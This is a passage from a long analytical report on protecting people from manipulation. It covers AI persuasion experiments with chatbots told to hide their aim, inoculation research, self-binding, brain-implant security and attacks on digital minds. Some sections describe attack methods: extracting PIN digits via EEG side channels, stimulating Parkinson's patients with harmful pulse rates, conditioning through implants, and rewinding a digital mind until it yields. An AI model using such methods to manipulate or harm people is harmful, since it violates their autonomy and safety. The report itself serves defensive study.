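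Advocates of free expression reply that a mandatory filter would give the government the same power that a manipulator wants. Philosophers can't agree on what manipulation is, so officials would have wide discretion in deciding which political arguments count as manipulation. Al-Rodhan (2026), in *The Future of Cognitive Security as the new SIXTH Domain Battleground*, warns that overly protective measures can make a society less secure, and points to Finland, which teaches media literacy from an early age. Education leaves people free to disagree with their teachers, but it works too slowly to help someone whom a swindler calls tomorrow.

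The case for central protection is much stronger for fraud than for politics. Courts already decide what counts as fraud, and a person loses little if a filter wrongly blocks an investment offer. For political and moral arguments, governments could require phone makers to let people choose among competing filters. Many people would keep the one that came with their phone, so its maker would still have a lot of power over what they read.

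## Refusing to listen and binding oneself in advance

Someone who doesn't trust any filter can still stay on her guard while an attacker talks, or refuse to hear him at all. Neither requires technology, but both can keep her from accepting good reasons as well as bad ones.

### Warnings and labels

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking with a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this knowledge protects them. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it using facts and evidence. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and an order to hide its aim.

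Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a disclosure, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. People learned almost nothing new from the label, because at least 98 percent of every group realized they were talking to an AI. Those who saw the instructions argued back more and thought less of the campaign behind the chatbot, but they didn't leave the conversation sooner.

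A less specific warning can also work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments in which Americans discussed housing or another political topic with a model that was trying to change their minds. Some first read that models can have goals besides accuracy and may present only one side. Warnings cut the change in opinion by 48 percent, and telling people which way the model would argue made no detectable difference. The warnings did not clearly reduce people's general trust in AI.

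Other warnings have failed. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that detailed labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but did not reliably make them less likely to accept its advice. One suggested reason is that labels give people a false sense of understanding the system. Labels may also fail to inform people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, shoppers who had seen "Sponsored" labels were as likely as the others to give up their book once the researchers explained the manipulation, so the labels had apparently not made them aware of it.

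A warning that halves persuasion is only a partial success, because a good defense should still let people be persuaded by good reasons. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that disclosing the instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 policies, though some of those policies presumably deserved more support. Their statistical method pulls the 60 estimates toward each other, so the effect may have been less uniform than it looks. A manipulator can also lie about its instructions.

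### Inoculation

Psychological inoculation takes its name from vaccination. People are warned that someone will try to manipulate them, see a weak example of the trick, and learn what is wrong with it. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five 90-second videos about tricks such as scapegoating and false dichotomies, using examples from comedy and other harmless sources. All five made people better at recognizing the trick in social media posts. The video on false dichotomies worked best, and its average viewer recognized the trick better than about 75 percent of people who had watched an unrelated video. In those first experiments, the videos improved people's judgment of which posts to trust only about half as much as they improved recognition, or less.

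The researchers also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and collected 22,632 answers to a one-question test. Viewers took the test within a day and recognized the trick more often than other users by at most about 4.5 percentage points, just below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, found no changes in what people posted on Twitter, but only about 7.5 percent of the accounts they targeted could have seen the video. They also cite earlier work in which the video's effect wore off within 48 hours.

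The main criticism of inoculation is that it may just make people more suspicious of true and false claims alike. Suppose a woman rejects 60 percent of false headlines and 30 percent of true ones. After training, she rejects 70 percent of the false ones and 40 percent of the true ones. Her *d*′, which measures how well she tells false headlines from true ones, is 0.78 both times. If one headline in 20 is false, out of every 200 headlines she now catches one more false one and wrongly rejects 19 more true ones.

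In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed five studies of two inoculation games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. They found that players rated more news false, whether it was true or fake, but were no better at telling the two apart. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports much the same result from new data.

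Larger reviews disagree. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation improved discrimination without adding suspicion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* covers 30 experiments with 30,530 people and reaches the opposite conclusion for inoculation and several other kinds of training. Paying people for correct answers did improve their discrimination, which suggests some of them could already tell the difference but weren't trying. A third review, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that inoculation reduced belief in false claims and increased belief in true ones. But Loughnan, van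 Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, have serious doubts about its methods.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Tom Stafford notes that all 33 experiments in the favorable review came from the research group that promotes inoculation. If the experiments share a flaw, such as unrealistically obvious false headlines, their number doesn't correct for it. Stafford also counts *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) as independent evidence against inoculation, but that study tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. Most of these lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones in the United States and Poland, and the American effects had disappeared a week later.

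Inoculation probably gives a small, short-lived benefit against tricks like the ones in the lesson. It is not much use against the most persuasive chatbots, which mostly supply facts.

### Arguments one cannot refute

A firmer defense is to decide that some arguments don't deserve a hearing. A well-known paradox seems to justify this for anything a person knows:

1. I know that *p* is true.
2. Evidence against a truth is misleading, so I know that any evidence against *p* is misleading.
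3. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
4. So I should disregard any evidence against *p* that I ever come across.

Saul Kripke presented the argument in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Gilbert Harman discussed a version of it in 1973. As the philosopher Rodrigo Borges recounts, Kripke did not publish his own version until 2011.

Harman's answer, now standard, is that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that was supposed to justify ignoring it. Suppose a woman drove her sister to the airport and is 99 percent sure that her sister is now in Lisbon, and we count this as knowledge. A neighbor then reports seeing the sister in town that morning. If the report is ten times more likely when the sister is home than when she is away, the odds that she is in Lisbon fall from 99:1 to 9.9:1, or about 91 percent. The sister is probably still in Lisbon, but the woman no longer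 knows it, so she no longer knows that the neighbor is wrong.

This leaves a gap, because the woman could decide not to answer the door to the neighbor while she still knows where her sister is. Kripke was interested in such advance decisions. Some philosophers reject the second step instead, arguing that someone can know *p* without being able to know that all future evidence against it will be misleading.

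Jeremy Fantl accepts part of the paradox's conclusion in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He defines open-mindedness toward an argument as a willingness to lose some confidence if every step seems compelling and you can't find the flaw. Most people aren't open-minded in this sense about Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, because they know that things move even if they can't say where the arguments go wrong. Fantl thinks the same can hold for controversial subjects such as vaccines or the Kennedy assassination, and that amateurs sometimes have more right to be closed-minded than experts. An amateur would expect a clever argument to look flawless to her whether or not it was. If she learned that the experts couldn't find the flaw either, she might have to reconsider.

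Fantl also thinks people should sometimes refuse even to discuss an argument they know is misleading, because pretending to have an open mind is manipulative and admitting to a closed one rarely persuades anyone. Miriam Schleifer McCormick replies that such discussions can be honest and useful, especially when a harmful false belief is spreading.

The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar position through experience. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes. The book seemed obviously right to him, then the rebuttals did, then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as convincing and contradicted one another. He decided to believe the professors and ignore arguments about ancient history altogether.

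This follows from Bayes's rule. How much an argument should move him depends on the ratio

P(sounds convincing | true) / P(sounds convincing | false).

If false arguments in a field sound as convincing to a listener as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true, and it should not change his belief. A superhuman persuader could bring false and true arguments closer to equally convincing on every subject, even for experts. Some arguments would still be worth hearing because the listener can check them without relying on how convincing they feel. For example, if a simple program can verify a mathematical proof, the listener doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it.

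Alexander admits that his policy has a drawback. He thinks that only people who never learn to ignore arguments can discover that something basic is wrong, though they are also more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky. The policy also depends on experts whose views the persuader hasn't already changed.

### When listening pays

Refusing to listen makes sense when the bad messages outweigh the good ones. Let *q* be the share of a source's messages that are manipulative, *g* the average gain from taking a good message seriously, and *h* the average loss from taking a manipulative one seriously. For someone who can't tell them apart, listening pays when

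(1 − *q*)*g* > *qh*,

or in other words when *q* is less than *g*/(*g* + *h*). If the gain and the loss are equal, she should keep listening until half the messages are manipulative. If a manipulative message does twenty times as much harm as a good one does good, she should stop once *q* exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. This is why it is sensible to hang up on unexpected calls from "the bank" but keep reading a newspaper that is sometimes wrong.

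Under this rule, a warning that halves the effect of every message leaves the threshold at 4.8 percent, because it halves both *g* and *h*. A filter that separates manipulative messages from good ones raises the threshold. If it blocks nine in ten manipulative messages and one in ten good ones, reading the rest is worthwhile when 0.9(1 − *q*)*g* exceeds 0.1*qh*, which holds for *q* up to 31 percent.

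A patient attacker can exploit the rule by sending forty useful messages before the harmful one. Then *q* is only 2.4 percent, but the harmful message can do far more than twenty times as much damage as a useful one does good. The adversary in the trust game did something similar when it repaid generously in the early rounds.

### How echo chambers use the same reasoning

A person rarely measures *q* herself, so whoever supplies her estimate strongly influences what she hears. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguished echo chambers from epistemic bubbles in a 2020 paper. People in a bubble don't hear other views, perhaps just because their friends all agree, and the bubble bursts when they come across the missing information. People in an echo chamber may hear other views often, but they have learned to distrust everyone who holds them. The leader predicts what critics will say and explains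 it as a sign of their corruption, so the leader looks more reliable when the critics say it.

This is very close to inoculation, which combines a warning, a weakened version of the opposing argument and a rebuttal. The method doesn't depend on the belief being true. William McGuire, the psychologist who developed inoculation, used it in the early 1960s to protect truisms such as the idea that people should brush their teeth after every meal.

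Suppose a cult member believes that 10 percent of what outsiders tell her is a trap, and that a trap does twenty times as much harm as an honest message does good. She is right to ignore outsiders under the listening rule, but ignoring them keeps her from finding out that the true figure is 1 percent. Nguyen emphasizes that such people may reason perfectly well from the information they have. They trust the wrong people, perhaps because they were born into the group.

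Fantl's argument is open to the same abuse, since the cult member will feel that she knows her leader is right. Fantl grants that his advice is incomplete until people can tell whether they know something, and that he offers little help with that. She could still notice some differences from the inside. Alexander deferred to outside experts on one subject, whereas an echo chamber discredits outsiders on nearly everything, and its leader benefits when she refuses to listen. She could also check the estimate of *q* by hearing out a few outsiders when little is at stake.

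Trust may have to come before argument, though. One of Nguyen's examples is Derek Black, who grew up in a prominent American white nationalist family and left the movement after a Jewish fellow student invited Black to regular Friday dinners.

### Tied to the mast

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax, and he ordered them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses listened and let the song change what he wanted, but he had made sure he couldn't act on it. The judge in *Bayesian Persuasion* would need to be bound in a similar way to hold out for 90 percent certainty.

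Psychiatry has a modern form of binding oneself in advance. In an advance directive, a person records which treatments she wants if she becomes too ill to decide. In a self-binding directive, she also asks doctors to treat her even if she objects at the time. Someone with bipolar disorder might write one because she knows that during a manic episode she will feel wonderful, refuse help and spend her savings. Dutch law has recognized self-binding directives since 2008. Tania Gergel and colleagues analyzed survey answers from 565 British people with bipolar disorder and found that 82 percent favored such directives.

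| | Ulysses | Person with bipolar disorder | Person expecting a superhuman persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the bond | Nearing the Sirens' island | Signs of illness that she listed while well | An attempt to do something she listed beforehand |
| Who holds the key | A crew that can't hear the song | Doctors, and often a court | Friends, a lawyer or a timer |
| What happens if the bond was a mistake | It ends once the ship is out of earshot | She can rewrite it when she recovers | It may last for years unless it expires |

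The trigger is harder to define for persuasion than for mania. Other people can recognize mania by symptoms such as barely sleeping, but someone who has just fallen for a manipulator may look exactly like someone who has just heard a good argument. It is therefore more practical to tie the bond to actions, such as giving away more than a tenth of one's savings or cutting off one's family, than to a judgment about the person's state of mind.

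Odysseus's plan depended on the wax in his crew's ears as much as on the rope, because the Sirens could have persuaded the crew too. Similarly, if a friend has to approve a large gift, the attacker can persuade the friend. A fixed time limit avoids this problem. GAMSTOP, for example, is a British scheme that lets gamblers ban themselves from licensed gambling sites for six months, one year or five years, and they can't cancel early. Waiting a month before any large decision can also help, since about three fifths of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions faded in that time. But the conversations have to stop during the wait, because a persuader who talks to someone every day can keep the effect going.

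Any bond may also restrain a person who has changed her mind because she learned something. A mistaken promise to wait a month delays her only by a month, but if she swears at twenty never to leave her church and makes her inheritance depend on it, the mistake may still harm her at sixty. Psychiatric directives reduce this risk because the illness comes in episodes and the patient can reconsider between them. A person whose values have changed has no comparable recovery after which to reconsider, so bonds against persuasion should expire, and they should restrict what she does rather than what she hears. Such bonds would protect her money and her family but not her beliefs, just as the ropes restrained Ulysses but didn't stop the Sirens' song from persuading him.

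### People who are certain and people who want to learn

Refusing to listen suits some people much better than others. Wei Dai pointed out that someone who is certain of her values can tell her AI to block every message that might change them. In the listening rule, she thinks *g* is zero for moral arguments, so any risk is reason enough to ignore them. Someone who expects to be wrong about some moral questions would give up her chance to find out if she did the same, because she would have to do her moral thinking alone. But if she reads other people's messages, an attacker may corrupt her values.

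Dai thought this would favor people with simple, fixed values in any contest to change minds. Suppose half the population is closed to argument, and each year attackers convert 2 percent of the remaining open-minded people to some fixed creed. Converts stop listening, so none of them change back. After 34 years about three quarters of the population is closed, though nobody has found a better argument. Well-meaning people might also join in. Dai admitted he might be willing to manipulate people whose values seemed very likely to be wrong, such as those who care only about the glory of their god, especially if they were trying to manipulate him.

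One reply to Dai was that it seems fine for people to lock in their present values, perhaps after their AI warns them of the risks. Dai answered that this might make sense if nobody could be mistaken about morality, but that nobody should be so sure of that.

The advantage of being certain is probably smaller than Dai's argument suggests. A closed group still has to trade, learn new science and bring up children, and information about all of these can carry moral influence. To block only that influence, its members need a filter that can recognize it, and open-minded people have the same difficulty recognizing manipulation. Open-minded people can also listen selectively, for example by discussing ethics only within a community they trust and comparing conclusions with other communities later. That should lower *q* but may also lower *g*, because the people best placed to notice a community's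 moral mistakes are often outside it.

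## Attacks through brain implants and stimulation

Refusing to listen does not protect against an attack that bypasses the senses. An attacker with access to a person's brain could read its signals, disrupt them, or stimulate neurons to make the person move, feel or remember something. Researchers have done all of these to some extent, but the most precise stimulation has been in mice, and much of the evidence about effects on people's moods comes from patients whose treatment had unexpected side effects.

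### What devices can do in 2026

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* describes active studies in which people with paralysis control a computer or robotic arm, and others in which software decodes words for people with severe speech impairments. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company has worked with more than 30 participants. The implant is still experimental, but Neuralink said in November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device.

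Deep brain stimulation is much more common. Surgeons place thin electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a pulse generator under the skin. More than 100,000 people had received it by the mid-2010s, mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease.

So far, the devices with the most channels for reading brain activity have had the fewest for stimulating it. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a 2020 survey in which Neuralink's design had 3,072 channels for reading and none for stimulation, while a Medtronic device had four of each. Four channels can make a brain region more or less active, but they can't target only the neurons that store a particular belief, and nobody knows which neurons those are.

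Devices outside the head are even cruder than implants. Headsets that record electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) cost a few hundred dollars. Magnetic coils can make a thumb twitch, and doctors use them to treat depression. But the coil has to be right next to the head, so it would be hard to use on someone secretly.

### Guessing secrets from a headset

In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2012), Martinovic, Davies and colleagues tested whether a malicious app could extract secrets through a gaming headset made by Emotiv. They relied on the P300, a small rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something that matters to them. Twenty-eight students watched numbers, months, maps or faces flash up in random order for about 90 seconds. Software then ranked the options by how strongly each student's brain had responded to each one.

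The top-ranked option was right for about 20 percent of students when the secret was the first digit of a PIN, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It was right for almost 60 percent when the secret was their month of birth, compared with 8 percent. The month result removed 43 percent of the attacker's uncertainty, leaving

(1 − 0.43) × log₂ 12 ≈ 2.04 bits,

which is about as much as if the attacker had narrowed twelve months down to four.

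The experiment was easier than attacking a real victim would be. The students had just memorized the PIN and knew they would have to enter its first digit, and the screen asked for their birth month before showing the months. An attempt to identify their banks from logos failed because they recognized all the logos. The method detects which item on the attacker's list stands out to someone, so it can't retrieve a thought that isn't on the list. Lange, Massart and colleagues (2018), in *Side-channel attacks against the human brain*, confirmed that an attacker can recover part of a PIN, but recovering all of it is still hard. With a 20 percent chance of getting each digit right, an attacker would get all four right about once in 625 tries.

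Old brain recordings may reveal more as software improves. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that decoded more than fifty kinds of mental process from brain scans that other researchers had archived for unrelated purposes. The paper also points out that brain signals can identify a person and, unlike a stolen password, can't be replaced. Collecting less brain data is therefore at least as useful as collecting less ordinary personal information.

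### A false fear in mice

The clearest case of writing to a memory comes from *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (Ramirez, Liu and colleagues, 2013). The researchers used mice whose recently active neurons made a light-sensitive protein, but only while a certain drug was absent from their food. They withheld the drug while the mice explored box A, so the cells that responded to that box became sensitive to light. The next day they put the mice in box B and shocked their feet while shining light on the box A cells through an implanted fiber.

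The mice later froze in fear in box A, where nothing bad had ever happened, but not in an unfamiliar box C. Mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein or got the shocks without the light didn't freeze in box A. When the researchers labeled the cells for box C instead, the mice feared box C. In another test, mice avoided a chamber they had been indifferent to, so the false memory changed their choices as well as their reflexes.

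The method failed in CA1, a neighboring part of the hippocampus, possibly because the cells activated by two different boxes overlapped by about 30 percent there, compared with about 1 percent in the area where the method worked. Even where it worked, both the false fear and the real fear of box B were weaker than fear from ordinary training.

Ramirez and colleagues linked a memory the mouse already had to a real shock, rather than composing a memory from nothing. They didn't need to know how a mouse brain represents a box, because the mouse's own brain activity marked the right cells as it explored. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, describes later experiments in which other researchers used light to bring back memories that mice had formed in infancy and forgotten. Doing any of this to a person in the same way would require genetically altering their neurons and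 putting a light source in their brain.

### Mood and impulse in patients

Doctors have changed people's feelings with electrodes, usually by accident. In 1999, Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described what happened when they tested electrodes implanted in the brain of a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. When they switched on one contact, she looked deeply sad within seconds and soon said she no longer wanted to live. The feeling lifted less than 90 seconds after the current stopped.

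*Brainjacking* (Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues, 2016) collects reports linking stimulation at particular electrode contacts to mania, hypersexuality and pathological gambling in patients with Parkinson's disease. Stimulating the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, has caused fear and panic in people being treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Case reports can't show how common such effects are, because doctors publish the striking ones. Some Parkinson's drugs also cause gambling and hypersexuality, so stimulation isn't always the cause. Bejjani's case is more convincing because the patient's sadness came and went with the current.

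In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man who became devoted to Johnny Cash's music after treatment with stimulation of the nucleus accumbens. When his stimulator ran down, he went back to his old favorites. The stimulation seems to have changed how strongly music affected him, but it was chance that led him to Cash. He had happened to hear one of the songs on the radio, and nobody had picked it for him.

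### From feelings to beliefs and values

| Access | What researchers or doctors have shown | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Picking out a meaningful item from a short list; decoding words a patient is trying to say | Reading a belief or memory the person isn't thinking about |
| Disturbing | Worsening a patient's symptoms; weakening a fear memory in mice | Erasing a chosen memory in a person |
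| Writing | Making mice fear a chosen box; causing sudden sadness or mania in patients | Installing a chosen belief or value in a person |

An attacker might be able to influence a victim's beliefs without writing them directly. Pycroft and colleagues worry most about conditioning, in which the attacker stimulates a reward region whenever the victim does something the attacker wants. They note that this would require continuous control of the implant and constant surveillance of the victim. An attacker could get both through a phone that runs the implant and displays the victim's messages, and could then, for instance, deliver a little pleasure whenever the victim read something by a particular politician. Bagley and colleagues add that crude changes in emotion or alertness could be enough to make someone too trusting.

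This is speculation, but it requires much less knowledge of the brain than editing a belief would. The main obstacle now is that few people have electrodes in the right place.

### Securing an implant

*Neurosecurity* (Denning, Matsuoka and Kohno, 2009) introduced the term "neurosecurity" for protecting neural devices from attack. Next Nature's *The Next Hacking Frontier* (2009) reports Kohno's complaint that engineers checked new devices carefully for safety and reliability but mostly ignored security. Pycroft and colleagues call taking unauthorized control of a brain implant "brainjacking". A "blind" attacker, who knows nothing about the patient, could switch off the stimulator, drain its battery or damage tissue. A "targeted" attacker would use medical knowledge. In one common treatment for Parkinson's disease, for example, 130 or more pulses a second relieve symptoms, while 5 to 20 can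 slow the patient's movements further.

Pycroft and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had tried to attack a patient through a brain implant, and *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (2018) still called such attacks hypothetical. But implants often fail on their own and doctors rarely investigate why, so they could mistake an attack for a fault. The devices do have security weaknesses. Boing Boing (2018) quotes researchers who worked out the wireless protocol of a widely used stimulator without physical access to the device. None of the seven earlier designs in the 2020 survey encrypted its data.

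**Built-in limits.** Most stimulators run software that refuses dangerous settings, but an attacker who replaces the software may be able to remove the limit. A limit in the circuitry would survive. It would prevent burns better than it prevented manipulation, though. A typical pulse of 3 milliamps for 60 microseconds, through a contact of 0.06 square centimeters, delivers

(3 mA × 60 µs) / 0.06 cm² = 3 microcoulombs per square centimeter,

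a tenth of the usual safety limit of 30. The mood changes in patients happened without damaging the brain, and the attack that slows a Parkinson's patient uses fewer pulses than the treatment does. A stricter circuit could allow only the settings that the patient's doctor has tried, at the cost of a clinic visit for every change.

**Authentication.** Schroder and colleagues recommend separate logins for viewing data and for changing settings, and updates that the device checks before installing and can undo. But an emergency doctor may need to get into the implant of an unconscious stranger. The researchers who worked out the stimulator's protocol proposed sending the access key through the patient's skin, which would let a doctor get it by touching the patient while keeping it from a hacker across the room. Logins don't protect patients from the manufacturer or from anyone who steals its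 keys. A captured filter poses the same problem.

**Working offline.** A stimulator needs a connection only to transfer data or change settings, so Schroder and colleagues want patients to be able to turn the connection off. Someone who speaks through an implant can't keep it off for long. Bagley and colleagues warn that even disconnected devices can leak information through heat, sound or magnetic fields, and that equipment costing a few hundred dollars can disrupt some electronics from up to about a meter away. Still, an attacker who has to be near each victim can't attack thousands of people from another country. But an implant kept offline misses security updates, and it may be in place for 12 to 15 years.

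**An off switch.** A headset is easy to take off, but stopping an implanted stimulator suddenly can bring symptoms back worse than before. A switch that restored the doctor's last settings would therefore often be safer than one that cut the power. A victim whose implant has made him feel wonderful may not want to use the switch, so a person he trusts could hold a second one, an arrangement like a psychiatric self-binding directive.

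### Rights over one's own mind

In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed several new human rights to address brain technology. A right to mental privacy would stop others from reading people's brain data without consent. Cognitive liberty would let people use brain technology or refuse it. Mental integrity would forbid manipulating someone's neural signals without consent in a way that harms them.

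The harm condition is a weakness, because an attacker could change a person's values and leave her happier. Ienca and Andorno also proposed a right to psychological continuity, which would protect a person's identity even when the change did no obvious harm. Cognitive liberty can conflict with security. Next Nature mentions patients who might hack their own stimulators to lift their mood, and it isn't obvious whether the device should stop them.

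Some legal scholars think new rights are unnecessary, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects mental integrity and international law treats freedom of thought as absolute. But courts have rarely had to decide what either protection forbids, so more specific rules could help.

Chile wrote such protection into its constitution in 2021, requiring the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the change, then sued Emotiv over recordings of his brain that the company kept. Emotiv made the headsets that Martinovic and colleagues had used. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to review the device. The case shows that a court can enforce mental privacy against a company that sells openly and keeps records, but it didn't involve anyone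 altering a brain.

American law also focuses on data. Pluribus News counts five states with neural-data laws: Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* explains that the first four define neural data differently. Connecticut's law covers only measurements of the central nervous system, according to Spivack and Victory's *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (2025), while California's also covers the peripheral nerves. A wristband that senses nerve signals to the hand might therefore be covered in California but not in Connecticut.

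Connecticut requires companies to get opt-in consent and assess their data practices every year, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *You Read My Mind*. State officials do most of the enforcement under the early laws, though Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) notes that some newer bills would let individuals sue. The federal health-privacy law doesn't cover most consumer devices, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws*. Solove (2026) argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* that protecting neural data isn't enough. That seems right, since a year of someone's chatbot conversations probably reveals more about her beliefs than an EEG recording.

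UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against non-medical use on children and warns employers against using brain data to monitor productivity. Governments can copy it into their own laws, but nobody can sue under it.

Medical device rules matter more than any of these against attacks that write to the brain. A 2022 US law requires companies to give the FDA their cybersecurity plans before selling a new connected device, a step that used to be voluntary. The EU puts medical implants that stimulate the brain in its highest risk class and those that only monitor it in a lower one. Such rules can keep an insecure implant off the market, whereas a lawsuit after an attack could compensate the victim but not restore her old values.

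## Tampering with the code and values of digital minds

A digital mind is stored as data, so whoever controls the computer can read and rewrite all of it, although they may not know what to change. To change a belief in a living brain, an attacker has to find the right neurons and get an electrode to them. Nobody has made a digital copy of a person yet, but developers edit AI models every day, and their methods work whether or not the models are conscious.

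### How close emulation is

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulations, which only match a brain's outputs, from emulations, which also reproduce the processes that cause them. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

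The main obstacle is a shortage of data, not of computing power. No method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The record is about half of an immobilized worm's roughly 300 neurons, for a few minutes. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain, but they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells.

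Work on the fruit fly is much further along. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems presented a virtual fly whose simulated brain steered a simulated body toward food. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that the simulation largely lacks learning and internal states such as hunger. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a reply from Bing Wen Brunton's team, which trained a system to walk a virtual fly's body using a worm's wiring. Realistic walking is therefore poor evidence that a brain model is right.

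In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated the wiring of one fly, with 172,433 neurons, without training it. They connected it to a virtual body by two fixed rules. The simulated flies reached 95 percent of the odor sources in a set of obstacle courses. When the researchers shuffled which neurons were connected, the flies reached only 18 percent, so the real wiring matters. But the wiring doesn't account for all of the behavior, because the researchers wrote the rule for turning toward an odor themselves.

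These flies are also easy to tamper with. The model sums up the balance between approach and avoidance in one number, normally about 1.4. When Minnick and colleagues fixed it at zero, the fly walked normally but no longer reached any odor source. In another experiment they imposed a punishment signal while the fly smelled an odor. This weakened some of a group of 8,377 connections, about 0.07 percent of the total. All 20 flies had reached the source before, and none did afterward. (In the unmodified network, punishment without the odor had the same effect, so the flies hadn't learned to link the two. They did so only after the researchers turned down one class of synapse.)

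A human emulation is probably decades away. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons guesses that an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could take three to eight years, with a mouse following in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s. The human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they wouldn't be copies of anyone in particular. AI could speed this up, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the physical work of scanning and testing would take about a year even with superhuman AI doing the research.

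### What control of the hardware allows

| Power | What an attacker could do with it | How the mind might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Experiment on a copy, or force it to work | The original couldn't |
| Pausing | Make the mind miss a vote or a deadline | By checking a clock it can trust |
| Falsifying its senses | Invent its friends, its news and its clock | By catching a contradiction |
| Editing | Change a memory, a belief or a value | By sensing something odd, unless the edit prevents that |
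| Rewinding | Try many approaches and keep the one that works | Only from a record that the attacker can't reset |

Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* imagines laws against most of this. For example, a server's owner couldn't significantly change digital people's surroundings without their consent, and would have to stop running anyone who asked. Such laws would be difficult to enforce because the abuse could happen unseen inside a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest sending in a digital mind as an inspector, which would report any crime and then discard its other memories of the visit. They also point out that aggressors would have an extra reason to attack a population of digital minds, because hacking or replacing it captures its economy intact, whereas killing a human population destroys its economy.

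An attacker who controls a digital mind's senses may not need to edit its code or values. The prosecutor in *Bayesian Persuasion* had to worry about unexpected witnesses, but a digital judge would hear only the witnesses the attacker let in.

### The rewinding attack

Paul Christiano, who argued that a well-matched AI could protect people from manipulation, describes a much harder case in *Secure homes for digital people*, in which an attacker rewinds a digital mind and tries a billion different inputs until one gets the desired response. If each new input works with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* inputs works is

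1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*pN*).

If one input in a million gets the mind to yield, an attacker who makes a million fresh tries has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Five million tries raise the chance above 99 percent, and with a billion, the chance of failure is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. The mind remembers only the last, successful conversation, in which someone made an argument that convinced it.

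The attacker can do far better by saving progress, as people do in video games. Suppose the mind must make three concessions in a row to give in, and makes each one only 1 percent of the time. Starting over after each failure, the attacker would succeed about once in a million tries. But if the attacker returns to the latest concession instead, each one takes about 100 tries on average, or 300 in all. Failed tries can also help, since the mind might reveal a secret that the attacker can use in the next conversation, when she won't remember revealing it. Bostrom and Shulman add that an attack perfected on one copy could work on all the others.

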